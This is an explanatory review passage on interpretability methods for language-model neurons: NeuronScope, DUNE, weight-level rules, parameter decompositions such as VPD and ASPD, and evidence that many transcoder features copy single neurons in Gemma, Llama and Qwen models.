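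*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) clusters explanations instead of texts. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of a neuron from the passages that activate it most, then splits them into single conditions such as "activates on the symbol #". The method groups conditions with similar meanings and takes one explanation from each group. GPT-4o rewrites each explanation in up to five rounds, proposing eight versions per round. A separate model predicts the neuron's activations from each version, and the method keeps the version whose predictions correlate best with the actual activations.

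The method found about five meanings per neuron for 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of Llama-3.1-8B. In Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B, it found between 2.2 and 2.5. Rewriting raised the average correlation in every layer tested, for example from 0.46 to 0.52 in layer 20 of Llama and from 0.52 to 0.62 in layer 18 of Gemma. Liu and colleagues compare the method numerically only with a version that lacks the rewriting step. They use only examples to compare their descriptions with those produced by Choi and colleagues' method, so it is unclear which method is more accurate.

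The number of meanings also depends on how GPT-4o words its explanations. For neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, the final list has six entries. Three of them concern the symbol # or the start of a comment in code, so the clustering may have split one behaviour into three. One of the original explanations was about calculation, but none of the final six is, so the clustering can also lose a concept.

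Maximising an automated score may also fail to improve a description. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, a manual check of 50 explanations of SAE features found that 38% were too broad, too narrow, wrong or otherwise flawed. Yet explanations written by human experts scored lower than those from the automated method. If the same is true for neurons, NeuronScope's rewriting could raise the correlation without making the explanation more accurate or easier to understand.

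## Splitting weights by the inputs on which they matter

ROTATE divides a weight vector without using any data, so its channels may include directions that hardly affect when the neuron fires. Other methods run the model first and divide its weights according to the inputs on which they contribute. Some split one unit at a time, while others split a whole weight matrix.

### Dividing one unit into subunits

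*DUNE*, short for "disentangling units with no error", replaces a polysemantic unit with several subunits whose incoming weights add up to the original ones. It assumes that different concepts activate the unit through different inputs.

A unit's pre-activation, its value before any nonlinear function, is the sum of its inputs' contributions plus a constant. Input j contributes wⱼqⱼ, where wⱼ is the unit's weight on that input and qⱼ is the input's activation. The method collects the tokens or image regions that activate the unit most strongly (400,000 of them in the main experiment) and lists the contributions for each. It treats each list as a vector and rescales it to length 1, so that only the pattern of contributions matters. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then finds dense groups of similar lists, determining the number of groups itself and leaving out ambiguous cases.

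Averaging the lists in a cluster gives each input a score for that cluster. To assign an input's weight, *DUNE* looks for the smallest set S of top-scoring clusters for which

ρ × (lowest score in S) > (highest score outside S)

The scores are absolute values, and ρ is a margin between 0 and 1. The subunits for the clusters in S share the weight equally, and the other subunits get none. If no set of clusters qualifies, all the subunits share it equally. The method tries 20 values of ρ for each unit and keeps the one that makes each subunit respond most selectively to its own cluster.

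Suppose a unit in an image model responds to dogs, violins and oceans, and ρ is 0.5. Three of its inputs might divide as follows:

| Input | Original weight | Scores for dogs, violins, oceans | Winning set | Weights in the three subunits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | dogs | 6, 0, 0 |
| B | 4 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | dogs and violins | 2, 2, 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | none | 1, 1, 1 |

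### Why the subunits must be added first

Dividing the weights in this way preserves the pre-activation, but the output would change if each subunit had its own nonlinear function. Suppose two subunits have pre-activations of 3 and −2, so that the original unit has a pre-activation of 1. SiLU turns 1 into 0.73, but it turns 3 and −2 into 2.86 and −0.24, which add up to 2.62. *DUNE* therefore adds the subunits' pre-activations and then applies any nonlinear function to the total, so the network's output stays the same apart from rounding errors.

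This also means that when a nonlinear function follows, a subunit's effect on the output depends on the values of the other subunits. Gated neurons would be even harder to analyze, because every subunit of the gate vector would interact with every subunit of the in vector.

The transformer experiments avoid this problem because the units they split have no nonlinear function after them. These units are the outputs of an MLP layer's final matrix, so each "neuron" in the paper is one coordinate of the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. Its inputs are the MLP neurons, and each subunit is a weighted group of MLP neurons that write to that coordinate. The experiments therefore don't show whether the method can separate the concepts that activate a single MLP neuron.

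### Results on images and text

Most of the tests used image models. The main test, on DINOv2, measured how similar the model's representations are for the images that most strongly activate a unit. The subunits scored 65 out of 100, compared with 36 for the original units and 57 for the best SAE. Splitting the weights at random also gave 36, so the improvement comes from the clusters and not just from having more units. A second test measured how well one concept predicts a unit's activation across all images. The subunits scored 34, the best SAE 33 and the original units 10. But on ConvNeXt V2, a convolutional network, the subunits scored 18.5 on the second test, barely above the original units (18.2) and below all four SAEs.

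The researchers also edited an image-captioning model. Zeroing the subunits that most supported an object removed that object from 69% of captions and left 56% of the other objects in place. The same edit on the original units removed only 19% of the target objects and left 78% of the others.

The results on language models were weaker. In two small models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B, the method split each unit into about 25 subunits on average. One unit in layer 16 of Gemma had the description "text describing software development and troubleshooting", although it also fired on ordinary conversation. Its 24 subunits included one for font styles, one for discussions of the Middle East and one for dates in system logs.

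In an intruder test, a language model is given four passages that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and must pick out the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In layer 16 of Gemma, the model's accuracy was 20.8% for the subunits, 20.3% for the original units and 28.4% for the best SAE that the researchers trained. When they counted only activations above 75% of a unit's maximum, accuracy rose to 38.3% for the subunits, though it reached 42.6% for one of the SAEs. The subunits seem to activate strongly on related text but also weakly on a lot of unrelated text. This follows from the rule for assigning weights, which leaves every subunit with a share of each weight that isn't assigned to a single cluster.

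### When does a single weight matter?

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) study individual weights, mainly in weight-sparse transformers, where training forces about 98% to 99% of the weights to be exactly zero. They set one of the remaining weights to zero, run the model on a body of text, and measure how much its prediction changes at each token. They then give the passages with the largest changes to a language model, which generates up to 100 short Python functions, each a candidate rule for when the weight matters. One such rule is that the current token is "import" or "from".

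To score a rule f, the researchers remove the weight everywhere except at the positions that match the rule. Let CE₀ be the original model's average loss, CE_f the loss with the weight restored only at matching positions, and ΔCE the increase in loss when the weight is missing everywhere. Then

recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀) / ΔCE

A second number, called inverse, uses the same formula but restores the weight only at positions that don't match the rule. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. For the rule about "import" and "from", recovery was 100% and inverse was 0%, so the weight matters almost only on those two words. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and matches no more than half of all positions.

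The inverse number adds little to the recovery number. If removing a weight at one position changed only the prediction at that position, recovery and inverse would add up to 1, and the score would equal recovery. The published examples come close to this, with pairs such as 0.96 and 0.10, 0.79 and 0.19, and 0.27 and 0.73. In practice, a weight passes if a rule that selects at most half of the text accounts for at least three quarters of the weight's effect. This is a loose standard, although many of the rules are much more specific than it requires.

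### A digit neuron with nine input weights

One neuron in a weight-sparse model of Python code fires mainly on numbers, so a description based on its activations would call it a digit detector. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and its pre-activation is the sum of nine products (plus any constant):

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each x is one coordinate of the residual stream. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a separate rule for each weight. Some weights matter on one-digit numbers, some on two-digit and some on three-digit, while others have more general or unrelated rules.

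Suppose x₁ is large on one-digit numbers and x₂ is large on two-digit numbers. The neuron fires on both "7" and "42", and its activation might be the same in both cases. Setting w₁ to zero would change the model's predictions after "7" but not after "42", and setting w₂ to zero would do the opposite. We can therefore distinguish the two cases by which weight affects the predictions, even if the neuron's activation is the same.

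A second example shows that weights can also have opposing effects. A neuron in a model trained on simple stories fires on verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". It has 86 nonzero input weights. Of the 20 with the largest effects, six matter on speech verbs, where they push the neuron's value up. Three push it down on words such as "thought" and "believed", and one pushes it down on "would" and "could". Another seven matter on commas and full stops, and the last three have narrower rules, such as one for the word "as". Not all of these rules pass the test; the one for "would" and "could" has a recovery of only 0.27.

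The method shows when a weight affects predictions, but a weight can change a neuron's pre-activation without affecting them. For example, the speech-verb neuron's pre-activation falls to about −7 on "is" and "are", and the model's nonlinear function turns any strongly negative number into almost zero. A weight could cause most of that fall without affecting the output, because the neuron would stay off without that weight. The researchers also acknowledge that knowing when a weight matters doesn't explain what it computes.

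### Why dense models do worse

The researchers compared two weight-sparse models with two ordinary dense ones. They wrote the rules using one sample of text and tested them on others. The strictest measure requires a high average score across ten new samples:

| Model | Interpretable on the original text (%) | On one new sample (%) | Reliably across ten new samples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
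| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Dense, Pythia-70M | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

The abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of these columns. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on simple stories, which have the same architecture. On the strictest measure, the sparse model's share of interpretable weights is about six times the other model's.

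This gap arises partly because single weights in a dense model have very small effects, which are hard to measure or describe. Among weights with a large effect on the loss, about a quarter were reliably interpretable in the sparse models, but the dense models had few or no weights in that range. A dense model's neurons could therefore still have structured inputs despite a low score. Each weight connects a neuron to one coordinate of the residual stream, and in a dense model that coordinate may not represent anything by itself.

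Training every model to be weight-sparse would take a lot of compute. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, cite an estimate that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability. The alternative is to look for better units in the weights of an existing model.

### Splitting a whole matrix

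Parameter decomposition writes a weight matrix W as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ

Each part is a rank-one matrix, so it can only read along one direction and write along another. For an input x, part c computes the dot product v_c · x and adds that multiple of u_c to the output.

How a part relates to neurons depends on the matrix. The inputs to an MLP's output matrix are the neuron activations, so v_c has one entry for each neuron and u_c is a direction in the residual stream. The out vector of neuron i is therefore

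outᵢ ≈ Σ v_c[i] u_c

where v_c[i] is the entry of v_c for that neuron. For the gate and in matrices, the roles are reversed, so v_c is a direction in the residual stream and u_c has one entry per neuron. In both cases, one part can involve many neurons, and one neuron can contribute to many parts. Treating every neuron as its own part is also a valid decomposition, but it leaves polysemantic neurons as they are.

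Suppose two neurons have the out vectors u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂. Part 1 of the decomposition reads the sum of their activations and writes along u₁, while part 2 reads the difference and writes along u₂. If both activations are 2, the layer writes 4u₁ because the u₂ components cancel. If the activations are 2 and −2, it writes 4u₂ because the u₁ components cancel. The decomposition would show that the layer writes only one direction in each case. Examining each neuron separately would not show this, because each out vector mixes both directions.

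A matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so a method needs some way to choose one that reflects how the model works.

### VPD

In May 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Paper Summary*, which describes VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition). VPD tries to split a model's weights into parts that are each needed on as few inputs as possible. For example, the weights that store the capital of France should be removable when the text is about something else.

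VPD trains the parts together with a second network, which predicts which parts the model needs on a given prompt. The parts must add up to the original matrix, apart from a remainder that VPD tracks separately. The model's predictions must also stay nearly the same when the unneeded parts are removed, wholly or partly and in any combination. During training, an optimiser searches for the combination of removals that changes the predictions most, and training then reduces that change. This is stricter than removing parts one at a time, which can make a part look unnecessary because another part does the same job.

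Goodfire applied VPD to all 24 weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model and found about 10,000 parts in use, many of them active in recognisable contexts. One part responded to the eyes of emoticons such as ":(". The researchers chose it for that input, then replaced the vector it writes with the unembedding vector for "o", and the model completed emoticons as shocked faces. The edit needed no training, and its side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, although fine-tuning performed better.

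### ASPD

*Weights Read and Write Features* introduces Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which ties each part to a feature of the model's activations. An encoder like that of an SAE reads the residual stream and selects about 32 features per token. Each feature switches on the part with the same number. If g_c is 1 when feature c is active and 0 otherwise, the method approximates the matrix's output as

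Wx ≈ Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

ASPD trains the features to rebuild the residual stream and the parts to rebuild the matrix's output. VPD's training objective depends partly on the model's final predictions, so its training signal has to pass through every later layer, whereas ASPD's comes directly from the matrix under study. A transcoder is a special case in which one vector determines both whether a part is active and how strongly.

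The researchers tested the method on one matrix in each of three models. For Gemma-2-2B, this was the MLP output matrix in layer 13. They also trained transcoders and VPD on the same matrix, as well as a version of VPD with ASPD's local training signal:

| Method | Intruder test (guessing gives 0.20) | Overlap between the tokens that activate different parts | Match between a part's inputs and what it writes |
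|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Transcoder | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| VPD | 0.20 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| VPD with local signal | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

VPD did no better than guessing on the intruder test, and ignoring its weak activations raised its score only to 0.22. It did better on GPT-2 Small, scoring 0.37 compared with 0.68 for ASPD. VPD's designers did not run these experiments, so better settings might have improved its results. However, Yan and colleagues also had trouble applying VPD to pretrained models. In their single-matrix tests, the original version of VPD didn't reproduce the model's behaviour accurately enough, so they left it out of their main comparison.

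ASPD's high intruder score is mainly evidence about its features, because the test uses only the text on which a part is active. The encoder determines where a part is active from the residual stream, without using u_c or v_c, so an ordinary SAE might score equally well.

The last column of the table is a better test of the weights. The researchers trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output and found the feature that each part affected most. A language model then rated, from 1 to 3, how similar the texts that activated the part were to those that activated the feature. The column gives the improvement over random pairs, so it can be at most 2. ASPD's 0.30 for Gemma is above chance but low, so you often can't tell much about a part's output from its inputs. The match was closer in GPT-2 Small (1.02) and in an attention matrix of Qwen-3-8B (0.61).

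Editing gave a similar result. When the researchers removed the parts with the most influence on one SAE feature in Gemma, the effect was 2.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random parts. Even so, that feature accounted for only 1.3% of the total change in feature activity.

ASPD also differs from *DUNE* and VPD in that its parts don't have to add up to the original weights, only to reproduce the matrix's output when the right ones are switched on. So when an edit subtracts a part from the matrix, training doesn't guarantee that the matrix contained that part.

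### Parts that involve few neurons

VPD and ASPD look for parts that each matter on only a few inputs, but they don't limit how many neurons a part involves. For the Gemma matrix, each v_c has 9,216 entries, one per neuron, and all may be nonzero. This makes it hard to use the parts to explain a particular neuron.

Sparse Weight Decomposition, the method that Yan and colleagues propose, limits the connections instead. It approximates a matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

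W ≈ AB

Here A connects the inputs to a set of intermediate units, and B connects those units to the outputs. Each unit is again a rank-one part, but it reads from only a few inputs and writes to only a few outputs. In an MLP output matrix, each unit therefore involves only a few neurons. The fit is most accurate for the kinds of input the model receives, which are estimated from a small sample of text. In a version that uses no text, all directions count equally.

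Yan and colleagues report that the method reproduced a model's behaviour as accurately as transcoders while using less than 1% as much data. At equal accuracy, it needed fewer connections to account for the model's performance on tasks such as working out which person a sentence refers to. They tested it on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B.

These results show that a few connections can carry out a task, but not that each unit represents one concept. The units have no switch like the one in ASPD, so a unit can contribute whenever any of its few neurons is active. If those neurons are polysemantic, the unit may be too. Each unit also writes to a few coordinates of the residual stream, and in a dense model those coordinates may have no individual meaning.

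## Transcoder features that match single neurons

Sparse Weight Decomposition uses small groups of neurons as its units, and the smallest possible group is a single neuron. In 2026, Stepan Shabalin co-wrote a paper which found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. Until recently, few researchers thought that single neurons would work as units. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which Shabalin wrote with Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, says it is widely recognised that most neurons are polysemantic. Dunefsky and colleagues had likewise described interpretable features as combinations of extremely many neurons. Several papers in 2026, including Shabalin's, gave reasons to doubt this view.

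### About 100 neurons for subject-verb agreement

A circuit is the set of components in a model that produces a particular behaviour. Earlier studies had found that circuits made of SAE features needed far fewer components than circuits made of neurons. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that this gap came largely from how researchers had compared the two.

Their main test was subject-verb agreement. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, a model should prefer "have" to "has", and the difference between the two logits measures how strongly it does. To test a circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers set everything outside it to its average activation and checked how much of the difference survived. They then set only the circuit to its average and checked how much was lost. (Papers on circuits call these measures faithfulness and completeness, but they are unrelated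 to the ROTATE tests of the same names.)

The first change Arora and colleagues made was to use the neurons' own activations. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, as *DUNE* does. A layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons but only 4,096 output coordinates, so each coordinate mixes the contributions of all the neurons. Using activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that features tend to align with neurons because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The architecture does not single out individual output coordinates in this way.

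The second change concerned how to choose the neurons. The score of a neuron is

(v − v′) × ∂m/∂v

where v is its activation on the sentence, v′ is its activation when the subject has the other number, and m is the logit difference. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between v′ and v. It is slow and can be noisy in deep models. The replacement, RelP, needs only one gradient. It freezes the nonlinear parts of the model at the values they take on the sentence, so that SiLU, for instance, becomes multiplication by a constant.

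A gated neuron still multiplies its gate product by its in product, so RelP would count the neuron's contribution twice without a correction. If the two products are 4 and 3 and the frozen constant is 1, the activation is 12, but multiplying each product by its gradient assigns 12 to the gate and another 12 to the in vector. RelP therefore halves each contribution to 6.

With these two changes, neurons did about as well as SAE features. Of the almost 460,000 neurons in the model, about 100 were enough to control agreement, and about 200 gave nearly perfect scores. The pattern was similar in two Gemma 2 models.

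This shows that few neurons matter for the task, but not that each is monosemantic. The test sentences follow four simple templates. If the averages come from the same sentences, they preserve whatever the sentences have in common, such as a verb coming next, so the circuit only has to convey whether the subject is singular or plural. The same neurons may also do unrelated things in other text.

A second experiment gives better evidence about what individual neurons represent. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 influential neurons for this question and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups. Changing a group's strength changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital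 of a different state. For most of 50 such questions, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of the capital. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, and they acknowledge that the full circuit is too large for a person to interpret easily.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed grammatical agreement through the training of Pythia, a family of small open models without gated MLPs. The models learned agreement within the first 2% of training, at first using a diffuse collection of neurons. The circuit then tended to shrink, although accuracy hardly changed. By the end, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the signal in the billion-parameter model. Sparse use of neurons may therefore develop during training, at least for a simple and very common rule of grammar.

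### Neurons on SAE benchmarks

*Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compares neurons with learned features on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. The table shows results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For "Top 10 neurons", the researchers kept only the ten largest activations at each token. The last column shows results for a layer with random weights.

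| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting when a unit fires from a description of it | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Detecting a given concept from a few units | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Separating two concepts that tend to occur together | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Share of the layer's output explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

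The researchers conclude that SAEs have only a small advantage. But the random layer does nearly as well as the real neurons on the first two tests, so these tests may not be sensitive enough to reveal a large difference. The top ten neurons are about as easy to describe as SAE features, but they explain only 16% of the layer's output, perhaps partly because keeping the largest activations discards strongly negative ones, which matter in a gated model.

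One of the researchers also inspected 50 units of each kind without knowing which were which. Between 8 and 11 of each kind responded to a recognisable concept. Another 16 transcoder features responded to something superficial, such as a particular word, compared with 6 to 9 units of each other kind.

The same paper compared the output directions of transcoder features with the neurons' out vectors. Only 3% of the 16,384 features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any neuron's out vector, and 66% had none above 0.3. The researchers suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons into simpler features or learned features that the MLP does not use. These percentages count every feature equally, regardless of how often it fires.

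### The two input directions of a gated neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski made a similar comparison in October 2026, but they matched inputs as well as outputs. A transcoder feature has one input direction and a gated neuron has two input vectors, so they found a single direction that approximates the neuron's response when it fires strongly.

Let g be a neuron's gate product and u its in product. If g is large and positive, SiLU hardly changes it, so the activation is close to g · u. Any such product is a difference of two squares:

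g · u = ¼ [(g + u)² − (g − u)²]

Since g + u = (gate + in) · x and g − u = (gate − in) · x, the activation is strongly positive when x points along the sum of the two vectors and strongly negative when it points along their difference. Three cases show how this works:

| g | u | g + u | g − u | Approximate activation | Exact activation with SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 1 | ¼ (49 − 1) = 12 | 11.8 |
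| 4 | −3 | 1 | 7 | ¼ (1 − 49) = −12 | −11.8 |
| 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The sum and the difference of a neuron's gate and in vectors are its "effective encoders". If the two vectors have the same length, the effective encoders are perpendicular, so the neuron can respond to two separate things, one with positive activations and the other with negative ones. This fits neuron 9005 in Gemma-2-2B-it, which fires positively on text about polarity and negatively on text about delay.

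Shabalin and Piotrowski derive the same directions from the gradient of the activation, which is approximately u · gate + g · in. In the first row of the table, the gradient is 3 · gate + 4 · in, which has a cosine of 0.99 with gate + in if the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long. In the second row, it is −3 · gate + 4 · in, which is close to in − gate. They give in − gate as the direction for negative firing, but a gradient points towards higher activations, and because the activation is negative here, that means towards zero. The neuron fires more strongly in the opposite direction, gate − in, as the table shows.

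A single direction is still an approximation. The sum g + u is 7 in both the first and third rows, so a transcoder feature that reads along gate + in would respond equally to both, but the neuron fires only in the first. In three layers of Gemma 3 4B, the average gradient at strong activations roughly matched the predicted directions.

### How common are neuron features?

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match the same neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski require a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the test, for both the encoder and the decoder. In most of the transcoders they examined, these features form a visibly separate cluster.

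The table shows results for four sizes of Gemma 3, using public transcoders with about 262,000 features each. The middle columns are for one layer, two thirds of the way through each model, and use a threshold of 0.6. The last column averages over the second half of the layers and uses a threshold of 0.7.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Share of all features (%) | Share of feature activations (%) | Share of activations, second half of layers (%) |
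|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 5.9 | 57.9 | 48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 8.9 | 63.8 | 53 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 15.6 | 73.7 | 43 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 37.1 | 82.8 | 55 |

Despite the large rise from 57.9% to 82.8%, the last column shows no clear trend with model size. Across all 13 transcoders, which also cover Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3, the average for later layers ranged from 14% to 59% and exceeded half in seven cases. Overall, neuron features account for roughly half of feature activity in the later layers of many models.

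Neuron features make up a much smaller share of the dictionary than of the activations because most other features rarely fire. In the 4B model, about 23,000 of the 175,000 features that fired at all were neuron features. These 13% produced 64% of the activations, so they fired on average about 12 times as often as other features. This helps reconcile the result with the earlier finding that most transcoder features match no neuron. Most features picked at random from the dictionary will be unrelated to any single neuron, but the features active on a particular token will often be copies of neurons.

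For features with an encoder cosine of at least 0.7, the matched neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature would fire. For features with an encoder cosine between 0.3 and 0.7, it predicted firing poorly, even though their decoders matched the neuron closely. We can therefore infer little about when a feature fires from a decoder match alone.

Neuron features fire only about a third as often as their neurons, even when a neuron counts as firing only if it is among the 32 strongest in its layer. A neuron feature can therefore show what a neuron's clearest activations have in common but miss many of its other activations.

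### Are the other features real?

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features are the main part of a transcoder that reflects the MLP's actual structure. As one piece of evidence, they trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. A feature that reflects something in the model should appear in both. They counted a feature as recurring if its encoder and decoder each had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a feature in the other run.

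In a dictionary of 262,144 features for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about 12,600 of the 14,200 neuron features recurred (89%), compared with about 7,800 of the other 248,000 (3%). Larger dictionaries had few additional recurring features. One with a million features had only about 22,000, close to the 20,480 signed directions of the layer's 10,240 neurons.

The low rate for other features is partly explained by their random starting directions, whether or not the features are real. Many of them had barely moved from those directions, and the median cosine between their encoders before and after training was 0.48. Suppose a feature in each run has a cosine of c with its own starting direction, and the rest of its direction is identical in both runs. The cosine between the two features is then only 1 − c², which is below 0.7 if c is above 0.55. The features would then fail the test even though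 the learned part of their directions was identical.

These results are for TopK transcoders, which keep a fixed number of features active at each token. The results were very different for JumpReLU transcoders, which learn a firing threshold for each feature. About 67,000 of their features recurred, but only 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no single neuron. In the one JumpReLU run with saved starting values, most features still in use had also moved far from those values. This exception is important because the Gemma 3 transcoders in the table above are JumpReLU transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they have not explained these features, so their abstract's claim that only neuron features correspond stably to the MLP is too broad.

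#### Small changes to the input

Another test asks whether a transcoder responds to small changes in its input as the MLP does. The Jacobian is the matrix that describes this response at a given token, with one entry for each pair of input and output coordinates. Each neuron contributes the product of its out vector and its gradient, and each active transcoder feature contributes the product of its decoder and encoder:

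J_transcoder = Σ d_f e_fᵀ

The researchers measured the cosine between this matrix and the MLP's own Jacobian, treating each matrix as one long vector. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about 0.3 for the neuron features alone, and about 0.05 for the other features. Keeping only the strongest neurons gave a higher cosine than the transcoders did, by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers.

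This is good evidence that neuron features are faithful copies, but weaker evidence that the others are artefacts. Suppose a feature represents two neurons that work together, so that its decoder is out₁ + out₂ and its encoder is e₁ + e₂. Its contribution then includes the cross terms out₁e₂ᵀ and out₂e₁ᵀ, which the MLP's Jacobian lacks. If all the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between the feature's contribution and the two neurons' true contribution is 0.71. For a group of n neurons it is 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 neurons. A feature that represents a large, genuine group would therefore score almost as low as an artefact.

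#### Removing features for arithmetic

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied addition in Llama-3.1-8B, which other researchers had traced largely to 28 neurons in layer 18. They found 87 features in a public transcoder for that layer that write to the same part of the residual stream as those neurons. Of these features, 63 closely matched one of the neurons on the output side, and the other 24 did not. Removing all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%, not far from the 23.6% left after removing the neurons.

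The researchers attribute this effect to the 63 features that match neurons, because removing only the other 24 made no noticeable difference. But removing only the 63 lowered accuracy to 75.2%, not to 30.6%. If the published figures all describe simple removal, removing the 24 has a large effect once the 63 are gone, perhaps because the two groups carry some of the same information. Such redundancy, which Shilov and colleagues also found among neurons, would be evidence against treating the 24 as artefacts.

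#### Starting from the neurons

Since many features stay near their starting points, the researchers also tried starting them at the neurons, by setting each encoder to one of the effective encoders plus a little noise. They then trained the transcoder as usual. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with a neuron rose from 11% to 92%, and the share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%.

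These figures depend heavily on the threshold. Only about 30% of features qualified when a comparison required a cosine of 0.6 with the same neuron on both sides. The encoders may also match mainly because training changed them so little. The result shows that neuron directions are a workable basis for a transcoder. In one setting, the new version left 20.9% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, versus 19.5% for the ordinary version, but it changed the model's predictions slightly less.

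### Where neurons do worse

Neurons are worse than transcoders at reconstructing a layer's output from a few active units. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest neurons gave a larger error than always predicting the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski reduced the error by training a matrix that adjusts the combined output of the kept neurons. The model's predictions then stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, although the reconstruction was still less accurate. They infer that some of what transcoders reconstruct has no effect on the model's behaviour. However, they trained the matrix partly to preserve the model's predictions and gave the transcoders no such correction, so the comparison favours neurons.

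Neurons also fail to represent many specific phrases. In one test, 1,500 two-word phrases, such as "social security", were each matched to the neuron and the transcoder feature in the first six layers that best detected them. A match counted as a success if the text that most strongly activated the neuron or feature contained the phrase. In Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features succeeded for 75.6% of the phrases, compared with none for neurons. This advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. In Qwen 3 4B, the rate was 21.7% for a transcoder trained to work with smaller dictionaries as well, but 2.6% for an ordinary one.

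A unit can help to detect a concept that its activity is correlated with, even if it mainly represents something else, so good detection scores can mislead. On 113 detection tasks outside the phrase test, the best single neuron in Gemma 3 4B scored slightly higher on average than the best transcoder feature (0.877 and 0.849, where guessing gives 0.5). In the phrase test, groups of eight neurons detected the two-word phrases almost perfectly, with average scores of 0.98 to 0.99, but none of the best single neurons fired most strongly on its phrase.

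The third weakness concerns moderate activations. In this test, a language model sees ten passages that activate one unit and ten that activate another, and must decide which of the two units a new passage activates. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages came from each unit's strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole activation range. Neurons may therefore look monosemantic only at the top of their range, where descriptions based on strong activations have the least to gain from ROTATE's channels.

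Learned features can have the same problem. According to *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025), many SAE features are interpretable only when strongly active. The test above suggests that the problem is worse for neurons, but the difference is one of degree.

### How several neurons can represent "red"

One example shows what a transcoder can add. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and examined the neurons active on that word in layer 22. None of them represented only "red":

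| Neuron | Strong activations |
|---|---|
| 5039 | "red", but also "transparent", "display" and "visible" |
| 7405 | various colours and the word "color" |
| 10102 | similar-sounding fragments such as "red", "ted" and "teddy" |

Together, though, the neurons can identify the colour. Suppose neuron 5039 has an activation of 5 on both "red" and "transparent", and neuron 7405 has an activation of 5 on both "red" and "blue". Their sum is 10 on "red" but only 5 on the other two words, so a feature that fires when the sum exceeds 7 would respond only to "red".

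A TopK transcoder had learned two features much like this. The strongest activations of both were all on the word "red". The decoder of one is approximately

0.68 · out₅₀₃₉ + 0.38 · out₇₄₀₅ + 0.15 · out₁₀₁₀₀ + 0.09 · out₄₁₃₇

The two additional neurons respond to the letter R and to fragments such as "rid" and "rip". Combining them with neuron 5039 raises the cosine with the decoder from 0.73 to 0.85. For the second feature, a combination of four neurons raises the cosine from 0.58 to 0.78.

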